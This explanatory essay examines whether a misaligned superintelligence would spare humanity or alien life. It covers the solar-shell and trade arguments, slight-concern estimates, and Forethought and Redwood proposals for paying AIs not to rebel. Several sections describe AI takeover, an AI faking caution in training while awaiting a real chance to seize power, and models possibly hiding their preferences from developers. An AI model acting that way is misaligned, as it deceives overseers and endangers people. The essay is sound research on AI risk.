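Even if an AI ends up wanting more than the Earth can supply, there might seem to be plenty for everyone, since the reachable universe has about 20 billion galaxies, more than two for every person alive. Some effective accelerationists, who want faster AI development, argue that superintelligences will leave us alone for this reason.

### A hole in the shell

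Yudkowsky answers them with a calculation in MIRI's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*. An AI that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors would have to leave a gap for ordinary sunlight to reach the Earth. Seen from the Sun, the Earth covers

πr² / 4πd² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

of the sky, where r is the Earth's radius and d its distance from the Sun. The gap would therefore take about 4.5 parts in 10 billion of the AI's income. The same share of the billionaire Bernard Arnault's $170 billion is $77, and Arnault doesn't send $77 to everyone who would like it.

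The estimate assumes that the gap moves with the Earth. A fixed gap would have to be a ring spanning the Earth's whole orbit, which would let through about 0.004 percent of the Sun's light, roughly 90,000 times as much as the moving gap.

Yudkowsky argues that whether Arnault would spend $77 on a cookie depends almost entirely on whether he wants one, and very little on his having $170 billion. He adds that an AI that wanted to keep us alive wouldn't need a large solar system to do it. Human bodies run on about 100 watts each, or 800 gigawatts for everyone, about two parts in a quadrillion of the Sun's output.

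This is a good answer to people who rely only on the size of space. It works only if the AI can always use a little more energy and has no reason to spare the Earth, and Yudkowsky has to argue separately that training would produce such an AI. An AI whose goal could be met with limited resources might never enclose the Sun, but the size of space still might not protect us from it, because it would start on the Earth and might find everything it needed here.

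### Why trade might not protect us

Perhaps humans could buy sunlight from the AI. David Ricardo's law of comparative advantage holds that two countries can both gain from trade even if one of them is better at producing everything. The MIRI essay illustrates this with two countries that each want 30 hot dogs and 30 buns.

| | Hours for 10 hot dogs | Hours for 15 buns | Total hours without trade | Total hours with trade |
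| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Freedonia | 6 | 4 | 26 | 25 |
| Sylvania | 10 | 10 | 50 | 45 |

Freedonia makes both buns and hot dogs faster than Sylvania does, but it still saves an hour by making extra buns and trading 30 of them for 15 of Sylvania's hot dogs.

The law compares trading with leaving each other alone. It says nothing about conquest. If Sylvania's land would save Freedonia two hours, Freedonia does better by taking the land than by trading. A selfish AI would prefer to trade with us only if

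gain from trade > gain from taking what we have − cost of taking it.

Yudkowsky compares humans to horses, which people sent to glue factories once cars could do their work. A horse could still pull a cart, but its work no longer paid for its hay. Similarly, for trade to persuade an AI to leave humans the Earth's sunlight, they would have to produce more with it, by the AI's standards, than the AI could. He thinks it would be odd if they could.

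An early AI might depend on people to run power plants and chip factories, and it might lose a fight with them. Trade could protect us during that period. But an AI that can build its own factories and launch probes to other galaxies probably needs nothing we make, and it would risk little by taking what we have.

### A very small amount of concern

Carl Shulman and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano accept that a completely indifferent AI would probably kill us, but they doubt that an AI would be completely indifferent. Sparing us would take so few of its resources that slight concern for us could be enough, and so could the prospect of trading with someone else who cares about us. A trillionth of the world economy is about $100 a year, and people spend far more than that protecting animals that can do nothing for them. Christiano argues that messy preferences with many separate parts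 are likely to include at least this much kindness.

Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* develops this reply. For the AI, the main drawback of keeping humans alive would be delay, because building factories as fast as possible might boil the oceans. The *Notes* estimates that the delay would probably be less than a month and would lose the AI well under a billionth of the resources it could eventually have. This agrees with Ord's figures, which imply that a month's delay would put about one in 60 billion of the reachable galaxies out of reach.

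A billionth can still be a great deal to an AI whose goal is linear in resources. A reader of the *Notes* imagines an AI that loses one unit of utility for each person it kills and gains 1,000 for each star it uses. Killing 8 billion people would lose it as much utility as giving up 8 million stars, so the reader supposes that it would slow its expansion to avoid killing them. But if 4 × 10²⁰ stars are within reach, it would wait only about 50 minutes to save everyone, because each year of delay loses it about 8 × 10¹³ units. It would leave a gap for sunlight, since that takes less than a millionth of a unit.

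The reply therefore works best if the AI's concern grows with its resources. Bostrom's multiplied goals, discussed earlier, have this property, but goals that are simply added together do not. An AI willing to give up a billionth of whatever it could have would wait about five years.

Redwood Research lists three other ways in which slight concern could fail:

- The AI might be impatient. At a discount rate of 1 percent a year, a month's delay loses about one part in 1,200, so a billionth's worth of concern would be far too little.
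- Several AIs might be racing to build industry. If a rival doubles in size every month, an AI that pauses for a month ends up half as big as the rival.
- The AI might never get around to it, as people often neglect things they care about very slightly.

An AI could also care about humans in the wrong way. If it valued something about us, it might replace us with something it liked better, such as simulated people who constantly praised its work. Or it might keep people in shelters, or as computer copies of their brains, while it destroyed the rest of the Earth. The *Notes* guesses that keeping only the copies might take just a trillionth of the AI's resources.

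The *Notes* estimates an 85 percent chance that the AI would be at least slightly motivated to keep us alive, whether from its own concern or from trade with others, such as aliens it meets later. It estimates that an AI takeover would kill about half of all people on average, with a 25 percent chance of extinction. Some of these deaths would come from the takeover itself, and slight concern would do little to prevent them. The reader with the 1,000-unit stars thinks there is at most a 15 percent chance that an AI would care even a little, and nobody has data that could settle the disagreement.

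Yudkowsky's argument works only if the AI's reasons for sparing us add up to less than a very small amount. For Christiano and Shulman to be right, those reasons must exceed that amount, concern people as we are, and not be outweighed by reasons against sparing us. Even then, we might keep only the Earth while the AI took everything else.

### Paying an AI not to rebel

We would be in a stronger position before any AI could take over. *Risk-Averse AIs*, Forethought's proposal from June 2026, recommends paying AIs for their work so that they have something to lose by rebelling.

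How much we would have to offer an AI to keep it from seizing power depends on how much it values additional resources. Suppose an AI values each additional unit of resources equally and has a 50 percent chance of taking over the universe. To keep it from trying, we would have to offer it more than half the universe, even if it fully trusted us to keep our promise. It probably wouldn't trust us that much, and an AI that did receive so much might soon be able to seize the rest.

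Forethought would therefore train AIs to have the bounded curve described earlier, 1 − e^(−αw), in which a higher α makes the AI more cautious about its wealth w. Let q be the chance that a rebellion succeeds, p the chance that we keep our promise, and x the payment. A failed rebellion or a broken promise leaves the AI with nothing, which has a utility of 0. Owning the universe has a utility of almost exactly 1. The AI cooperates if

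p(1 − e^(−αx)) > q.

Rearranging gives

x > (1/α) ln[p / (p − q)].

With α = 0.01, p = 0.51 and q = 0.5, the minimum payment is 100 × ln 51, or $393.18, so the AI prefers a 51 percent chance of $394 to a 50 percent chance of everything. If α is 10,000 times smaller, the payment is 10,000 times larger, about $3.94 million. An AI that discounts the future at 10 percent a year would value these two sums the same as wages of about 10 cents and $1,000 a day.

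The more the AI trusts us to pay, the smaller the payment can be. If it is 90 percent sure that we will, $82 is enough. But if it thinks a rebellion is at least as likely to succeed as we are to pay, no sum will work. This is the proposal's most important limit, because an AI capable of claiming the stars might be almost certain of success. Forethought answers that less powerful AIs will come first, and we could pay them to reveal their misalignment or to help align their successors.

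An AI can also be too cautious. With α = 1, it would rather try to steal $10 with a 99 percent chance of success than accept a 51 percent chance of $394.

The payments have to be real money or computing power, which the AI could spend on its own goals after some vetting. Points would be easier to hand out, but an AI could be cautious about points and still risk everything for more paperclips. Forethought conjectures that caution about resources would shape the AI's final goals too, because resources are useful for almost any goal. If a rational AI valued every paperclip equally and knew that each dollar bought the same number of them, it could not be cautious about dollars.

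Nobody can safely test an AI's caution by giving it a real opportunity to take over the world. Developers could train it to be cautious with prizes below $1,000 and check whether it stays cautious at $100,000. In Forethought's early experiments, caution learned at low stakes carried over substantially, though imperfectly, to astronomical ones. But an AI that already wanted galaxies and understood its training could make all the cautious choices while waiting for a real opportunity to take over.

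Threats are another weakness. Forethought considers an AI with α = 0.01 that likes blue paperclips and hates red ones equally. This AI would give up any number of blue paperclips to avoid a one-in-100-million chance of 2,000 red ones. An enemy could exploit this by threatening to make red paperclips unless the AI rebelled.

Developers have some advantages over such an enemy. They can watch the AI more closely, build a record of keeping their word, and pay it extra for reporting threats. These advantages help if the AI can use its pay to offset some of the harm, but much less if the enemy can credibly threaten something that no payment would offset.

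### Wants that take little to satisfy

Redwood Research makes a related proposal for AIs that already have some unintended wants, such as a high score from a grader. It compares these wants to hunger. Almost anyone would steal if they had no other way to eat, but someone who gets hungry can still be a good person as long as there is food.

Developers would first run honest experiments to find a reward that the AI likes as much as a 99 percent chance of whatever inexpensive thing it wants most. They would then give it that reward after every task unless they caught it undermining them. An AI with no other unintended wants should rebel only if

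chance of success > 0.99 × chance that developers keep paying.

If it were 95 percent sure of being paid, it would need a better than 94 percent chance of success.

The difficulty is finding out what else the AI wants. If nine tenths of an AI's unintended motivation is for high scores and one tenth is for galaxies, satisfying its desire for scores could leave its desire for galaxies to determine what it does. Redwood Research notes that, similarly, well-fed subjects who oppose their government have more time to organize a rebellion. The AI would still have rewards to lose, so it would be more careful than an AI that wanted only galaxies.

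Asking an AI what it wants may not help much. When Redwood Research explained the proposal to Claude Opus 4.6 and offered it a reward, the model generally denied having preferences of its own. That might be true, or the model might have learned that developers disapprove of such preferences.

Both proposals could also deprive people of early warnings. A reader of Forethought's newsletter objects that if payments keep weaker AIs from rebelling, the first rebellion will come from an AI that nobody can stop. Forethought replies that an AI paid to show convincing evidence of its misalignment would provide a similar warning without the damage. This works for AIs that a payment can satisfy, but the AIs most likely to claim the stars have the least reason to confess. Redwood Research accepts that its proposal would leave researchers with fewer natural examples of misbehavior to study, but thinks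 the benefits are worth it.

### Dividing the reachable universe

The same reasoning applies when the offer is in stars. Suppose an AI has a 50 percent chance of winning all 4 × 10²⁰ reachable stars and otherwise gets none. The table shows how many guaranteed stars it would value as highly as that gamble under each of the earlier utility curves, with R counted in stars.

| Shape of goal | Guaranteed offer worth as much as the gamble |
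| --- | --- |
| Linear | half the universe |
| Square root | a quarter of the universe |
| Logarithmic, ln(1 + R) | 20 billion stars, a fifth of the Milky Way |
| Bounded, R/(1 + R) | 1 star |
| Satiable at one star | half a star |

A party with limited wants and one with unlimited wants can both gain a lot from a bargain. Suppose humanity would be content with one galaxy, a paperclip maximizer wants all of them, and each has an even chance of winning a war. If humanity takes one galaxy and the AI takes the other 20 billion or so, each gets all or nearly all of what it wants, instead of a 50% chance at it.

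Two paperclip maximizers that wanted different kinds of clip would gain much less from a deal. Any galaxy one received would be lost to the other, so they would gain only by saving what a war would destroy. They would have more to trade if they differed in patience. An impatient AI could take the nearby stars and leave the distant galaxies, which are worth almost nothing to it, to a patient one.

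The size of the universe helps the weaker side here. If humanity had only a one-in-a-million chance of defeating the paperclip maximizer, removing that risk would be worth up to a millionth of the universe to the AI, or about 20,000 galaxies. It could offer us one galaxy and still gain far more than it gave up.

It would be hard to make the AI keep its promise. Once we had given up our means of resisting, it would gain by taking our galaxy too, unless it valued keeping its word or expected someone else to punish it. The two sides could try to solve this by designing the probes together and checking their instructions before launch, since neither could recall them later. But we would have to inspect a superintelligence's work well enough to notice any cheating.

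## What expansion would do to alien life

Bargains and payments protect only beings that an AI knows about and has some reason to deal with. Microbes on a distant moon have nothing to offer it, and neither does a civilization that might arise there a billion years later. An AI from Earth could harm the microbes or prevent the civilization from arising, even if it had no hostility toward either.

### Ways to harm life elsewhere

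An AI that surrounds a star with solar collectors darkens the planets beyond them, and one that takes planets apart kills whatever lives there. Indifference to life would be enough for an AI to do either. Sparing the light for a planet like the Earth would take only a tiny share of its star's output, but the AI would have to care enough to give up that share. It would also have to look for life, and microbes under the ice of a dark moon would be easy to miss among the 100 billion or so star systems of a large galaxy.

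Much of the alien life lost to an AI's expansion might be life that had not yet evolved. A probe that came to Earth two billion years ago would have found little besides single-celled life. If it had used the planet for material, humans would never have evolved. Many stars will far outlast the Sun, so their planets might produce life long after a probe arrives. An AI might also prevent later life on purpose, because a planet with microbes could eventually produce a rival.

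Destroying or confining a civilization requires a hostile or strategic motive. Naudé (2023), in *Extraterrestrial Artificial Intelligence*, uses game theory to argue that an alien AI would be a danger to us, and the same reasoning applies to an AI from Earth that finds another civilization. Neither side can be sure what the other wants, and a weak civilization might suddenly become very powerful. In Naudé's game, the side that discovers the other can strike or do nothing. Striking is always better because it destroys the other side and removes a future threat, while doing nothing brings no gain.

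This conclusion assumes that a strike has no downside for the attacker and never fails. Naudé mentions that an attack might reveal the attacker's position, but the game leaves this out. Suppose a young civilization has a one-in-a-million chance of ever destroying the AI, but attacking that civilization has a one-in-100,000 chance of provoking someone stronger who would. The AI would then be safer not attacking, though it might still confine the civilization, for instance by stationing probes nearby to stop any spacecraft from leaving.

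An AI could also use signals to attack places its probes hadn't reached. Naudé describes a suggestion that aliens might broadcast plans for a bomb disguised as something useful, or a program that takes over the computers of whoever downloads it. If we ignore the expansion of space, a signal to a galaxy a billion light-years away would arrive 250 million years ahead of a probe traveling at 80 percent of light speed.

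Other expanders might fight back. *Quantifying anthropic effects on the Fermi paradox* (Finnveden, 2019) contrasts two views of how likely this is. Phil Torres seems to think that most civilizations would attack their neighbors to avoid being attacked first. Anders Sandberg suggests that a defender might be able to ruin everything an invader could want, which would remove the reason to invade.

Cook (2022) considers an extreme form of this defense in *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model*. If empty space is not in its lowest-energy state, a weapon or an accident might push one spot into a lower state. The change would spread at nearly the speed of light and destroy everything in its path. Cook calls the idea highly speculative. The danger would last until about 200 billion years after the Big Bang, when the expansion of space will have carried groups of galaxies too far apart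 for the destruction to spread between them. Cook thinks the most important use of such models is in designing AI. An AI's values and commitments may become permanent, so developers might be able to make it less likely to fight the expanders it meets.

The AI might also create minds that suffer. Brian Tomasik, in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering* (2011), argues that an intelligent paperclip maximizer would need robots to run its mines and factories and would do scientific research, perhaps including experiments on creatures that can feel. It might simulate evolution on many planets to learn what kinds of aliens it could meet, or simulate huge numbers of battles to plan a war. Some of these programs might resemble the pain systems in our brains closely enough to suffer, though nobody knows whether they would, and an AI indifferent to suffering would have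 no reason to find out.

These minds could easily outnumber any wildlife that the AI wiped out, because life on a planet uses so little of its star's energy. The Earth receives about one part in 2 billion of the Sun's light. If an AI used all of a star's light for computing, and its programs contained only a billionth as much suffering per joule of starlight as a planet's wildlife, their total suffering would still be about twice as large.

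The table compares two less ambitious kinds of AI, one that wants only its own star system and one that spreads quietly without using much matter.

| Harm | Motive needed | AI content with one star system | Quiet AI with probes everywhere |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Using up inhabited systems | Indifference | Avoids it | Mostly avoids it |
| Preventing later life | Indifference, or fear of future rivals | Avoids it unless afraid | Avoids it unless afraid |
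| Destroying or confining civilizations | Hostility or strategy | Possible if afraid | Possible, and its probes are already in place |
| War with other expanders | Strategy, or competition for the same space | Unlikely to provoke it | Might provoke it |
| Creating suffering minds | Indifference | Possible at home | Possible, mainly at home |

A limited appetite therefore protects alien life from being used as raw material, but it doesn't protect a civilization that the AI fears.

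### How many worlds are at stake

Armstrong and Sandberg count 4.13 billion galaxies within range of probes launched at 99 percent of the speed of light. If one technological civilization arises per million galaxies, an AI with such probes could affect about 4,000 civilizations. If one arises per ten billion galaxies, the expected number is 0.4, and the chance that the AI would affect none is about two in three. Probes launched at half the speed of light could reach only 116 million galaxies, which would contain about 116 civilizations at the first rate.

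Most of these civilizations might not be alive when the probes arrive. Suppose that the 4,000 arise at random times over 10 billion years and that each lasts a million years. Each then has one chance in 10,000 of being alive when the probes reach it, so the AI would find fewer than one living civilization on average. The rest would have died out already or not yet arisen. Unless civilizations last a very long time, the AI would prevent far more of them from arising than it would kill.

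Simple life could be much more common. If it arose only once per galaxy, the AI could reach about 4 billion living worlds. If it arose in one in a million star systems, a galaxy of 100 billion systems would have 100,000 living worlds, and the AI could reach about 400 trillion.

All these rates are invented, because nobody knows the real ones. Sandberg's *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* explains how such estimates mislead people. To estimate the number of civilizations, people multiply several factors, such as the share of suitable planets on which life begins. They admit that some factors are very uncertain, but pick a representative value for each and end up with a single number.

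Finnveden adapts a distribution from Sandberg and two coauthors in which the number of times life would begin on a suitable planet has a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude. If life began 10⁵⁰ times less often than at the rate that gives 4,000 civilizations, the chance of even one other civilization within reach would be less than one in 10⁴⁶.

### What others would have done with the space

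If humanity died out without leaving an AI behind, aliens might eventually settle some of the galaxies that our descendants would have used. Let S be the amount of space that our descendants would have claimed, and q the share of it that aliens would otherwise have used. Let v be the value of what humans would have done with each unit of space, and a the value of what aliens would have done with it. The loss from human extinction is then

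S × [(1 − q)v + q(v − a)].

The first term covers regions that nobody else would have used, where all the value is lost. The second covers regions that aliens would have used, where the loss is only the difference in value between a human future and an alien one.

Now suppose that a misaligned AI replaces humanity, claims the same space, keeps everyone else out, and makes nothing of value. The loss is

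S × [(1 − q)v + qv],

which is simply Sv. It exceeds the loss from extinction by Sqa, the value of everything the aliens would have done in the space that the AI took from them.

Finnveden estimated q with a simulation. He represented 400 billion galaxies by about 100,000 points, let civilizations arise at random, and had them spread at 80 percent of light speed. Whoever reached a region first kept it. He set the rate at which expanders arise by combining the self-indication assumption, which favors a universe full of observers like us, with the fact that no expander has reached our galaxy. He calculated that about 17 quadrillion Earth-like planets were near enough and old enough for an expander from them to have reached us. His median estimate is that one such planet in 26 quadrillion produces an expander, so on average 0.7 expanders should have arrived by now.

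With these assumptions, expanders from Earth would claim about 5 percent of the space they could reach. Aliens would otherwise have used 64 percent of that space, which Finnveden's summary rounds to 70 percent. When Finnveden changed the assumptions, the alien share ranged from roughly 50 to 80 percent. *Other Civilizations Would Claim 84+% of Our Cosmic Resources* gives a higher figure.

The next table uses 64 percent and measures value so that a human future is worth 1 per unit of space.

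| Value of an alien future per unit of space | Loss if humans die out | Loss if an AI takes the space | AI loss compared with extinction loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (as good as ours) | 0.36 | 1 | 2.8 times |
| 0.5 (half as good) | 0.68 | 1 | 1.5 times |
| 0 (worthless) | 1 | 1 | the same |
| −1 (as bad as ours is good) | 1.64 | 1 | 0.6 times |

If alien futures are as good as ours, preventing the AI's expansion is 2.8 times as valuable as preventing extinction. A commenter on *Alien colonization of Earth's impact on the relative importance of reducing different existential risks* gets a factor of about three from the rounded 70 percent. With 84 percent, it would be about six. In the last row, where aliens would fill space with misery, an AI that made only paperclips would be better than extinction because it would keep them out. But if the AI created enough suffering minds to make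 each unit of space worth −1, its loss would be 2 in every row, and extinction would always be better.

The comparison assumes that the AI expands. Another commenter on the same post points out that many AI catastrophes might leave aliens free to settle the galaxy. For example, an AI could destroy humanity and then break down or stay on Earth.

*Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations* suggests that, as a precaution, developers could give an AI an active desire not to colonize space, then remove that desire once they had made the AI willing to accept correction. If the AI were misaligned, the desire might at least keep it away from other civilizations. But this would help only if the same training produced this desire while failing to produce the other goals the developers intended.

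### How the estimate depends on anthropic reasoning

Finnveden's 64 percent is only as reliable as the self-indication assumption. Cook extended the grabby aliens model and tried several ways of reasoning from our existence. Under self-indication, there are almost certainly many other expanders in the part of the universe we could affect. Under the self-sampling assumption, Cook is about 85 percent confident that there are none. That figure depends heavily on whether planets around stars that outlive the Sun can support advanced life. If we assume they can, self-sampling also predicts other expanders.

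The disagreement matters even more than the two probabilities suggest, because an AI would claim much more space in a universe without rivals. Suppose Earth's expanders have an 85 percent chance of getting the whole reachable universe to themselves, and a 15 percent chance that Finnveden's results apply and they get 5 percent of it. On average, they would claim about 86 percent of the reachable universe but take only about half a percent of it from aliens, so q would be less than 0.01 and extinction would be almost as bad as an AI takeover.

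Someone who rejects self-indication might still have to plan as though aliens were common. A large enough universe contains exact copies of us who make the same choices we do. If civilizations are common, there are more copies, so each choice affects more places. Finnveden and Cook conclude that someone who wants the greatest total welfare and counts the effects of all these copies should act as if aliens will settle much of the space around us. Cook finds that someone who cares about average welfare should usually act as if we are alone.

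The formula counts only space, so it leaves out anyone killed when the probes arrive. It also assumes that twice the space is worth twice as much, which Finnveden acknowledges may not be true under more complicated moral theories. If aliens would be content with one galaxy, an AI that left them that galaxy and took the rest would cause them little loss.

It also leaves out war. In Finnveden's simulation, aliens would eventually reach 64 percent of the regions that Earth's expanders had claimed first, and might want to fight for them. Some of these regions would have been contested even without us, but expansion from Earth would raise the number of interested parties from one to two or more in about 1.7 percent of the space we could reach.

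### Human expansion by comparison

A human-directed civilization might also enclose stars, take planets apart, and reach a galaxy before the aliens who would otherwise have settled it. *Parfit + Singer + Aliens = ?* argues that if alien life were nearby, most of the gains from human expansion would come at the expense of another civilization. From an impartial point of view, humanity would then matter much less to the long-term future.

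The Sentience Institute points out that giving priority to preventing extinction assumes human expansion would be highly positive. Tomasik doubts this, and thinks there is about a 70 percent chance that expansion would cause more suffering than it prevents. Humans might spread wild animals to other planets, where most would die painfully soon after birth. Humans might also simulate nature for research or pleasure. He thinks simulations made by humans might be more likely to suffer than ones made by aliens, because humans would tend to simulate minds like their own.

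How bad it would be to spread animals depends on how much each one counts. Brauner and Grosse-Holz, in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive* (2018), modeled a future in which a civilization like ours takes its animals into space. When they weighted each creature by its number of neurons, the total was positive because happy humans outweighed suffering animals. When they used the square root of that number, which gives small animals far more weight, the total was negative. They stress that other uncertain assumptions could also reverse the result.

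Still, Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect human expansion to go better than expansion by a misaligned AI. People care about others to some extent, and future people may care about more kinds of beings than we do. A misaligned AI with unrelated goals would probably not care about the digital minds it created as tools. Humans might also choose to stop expanding, but Brauner and Grosse-Holz think this possibility adds only a little value, because people wise enough to stop would probably have expanded fairly humanely anyway.

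Humans might even help alien life. The philosopher David Pearce has proposed "cosmic rescue missions" to relieve the suffering of wild animals on other planets. Tomasik likes the idea but points out that we haven't found any such animals, that they might not be able to suffer, and that environmentalists might want to leave them alone.

Whether human expansion would reduce suffering overall depends partly on who would otherwise take the space. In an example with invented numbers, Tomasik supposes that aliens would cause one unit of suffering and humans in full control would cause half a unit. But he gives even odds that humans would lose control to an AI or to other forces as harmful as the aliens, so expansion from Earth would cause 0.75 units on average. Expansion would then reduce expected suffering only if there were more than a 75 percent chance that aliens would colonize the same space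 if humans didn't.

The threshold rises if AI is worse than aliens. If a runaway AI would cause ten units of suffering, and aliens are as likely to lose control of their AI as we are, one would have to be more than 95 percent sure that someone else would take the space. If the AI caused no suffering, the threshold would be 50 percent.

According to Brauner and Grosse-Holz, people who expect human expansion to do harm should be less willing to accept human extinction if the alternative is other expanders who would probably do more harm, rather than an empty universe. People who are hopeful about human expansion should adjust their view less, in a direction that depends on whether they expect aliens to do good or harm.

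### What we might owe to alien life

People disagree about which living things matter morally. If only beings that can feel matter, an AI that sterilized 4 billion worlds of microbes would have harmed nobody, except perhaps by preventing such beings from evolving there. Someone who values species or working ecosystems for their own sake would consider it an enormous loss. Brauner and Grosse-Holz count only the welfare of individuals and acknowledge that this is very different from valuing ecosystems.

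Another disagreement concerns beings who never come to exist. On the total view, which adds up the welfare of everyone who ever lives, preventing a good life is a loss of the same kind as cutting one short. On person-affecting views, an act can be bad only if it is bad for someone, and preventing a person from existing is bad for no one. In the earlier example with 4,000 civilizations, the loss on the total view includes every later civilization that the AI prevents, which could be thousands, while on a person-affecting view it includes only those alive when the probes arrive, fewer than one on average.

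People who prioritize reducing suffering may consider some of this prevention good. If most wild animals on other worlds would have short and painful lives, an AI that kept them from evolving would prevent that suffering. On a strict version of this view, a universe of paperclips could be better than one full of flourishing civilizations that also contained some misery. The minds that the AI created as tools would then matter more than anything it destroyed. Despite his pessimism, Tomasik doesn't recommend trying to stop space colonization. He expects such attempts to fail, and would prefer that people worried about suffering accept expansion in return for safeguards against suffering.

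The formula above counts only the value lost to the AI's expansion, so a view based on rights would judge that expansion differently. A civilization has a strong claim to its own planet, and perhaps to its own star system. Its claim to a galaxy that its descendants might reach in a billion years is much weaker. On this view, an AI that invaded an inhabited system would do a serious wrong, but one that reached an empty galaxy first might not wrong anyone.

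People who agree that alien lives matter may still disagree about how much alien civilizations are worth. Finnveden notes that if there are no objective moral truths, humans are more likely than aliens to share your values, which is a reason to value alien civilizations less than human ones. He adds that different civilizations might come to have similar goals, so the difference in value could be small. Bostrom objects to caring only about humans and other life from Earth, which he compares to individual selfishness.

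People planning an expansion could satisfy several of these views without giving up much. If one star system in a million has life, they could leave all of those systems alone and lose only a millionth of the stars. They would lose the same fraction by leaving a whole galaxy to each civilization, if there is one civilization per million galaxies. Protecting life that has not yet begun would mean leaving many more systems alone, because nobody can tell which lifeless planets will produce it.
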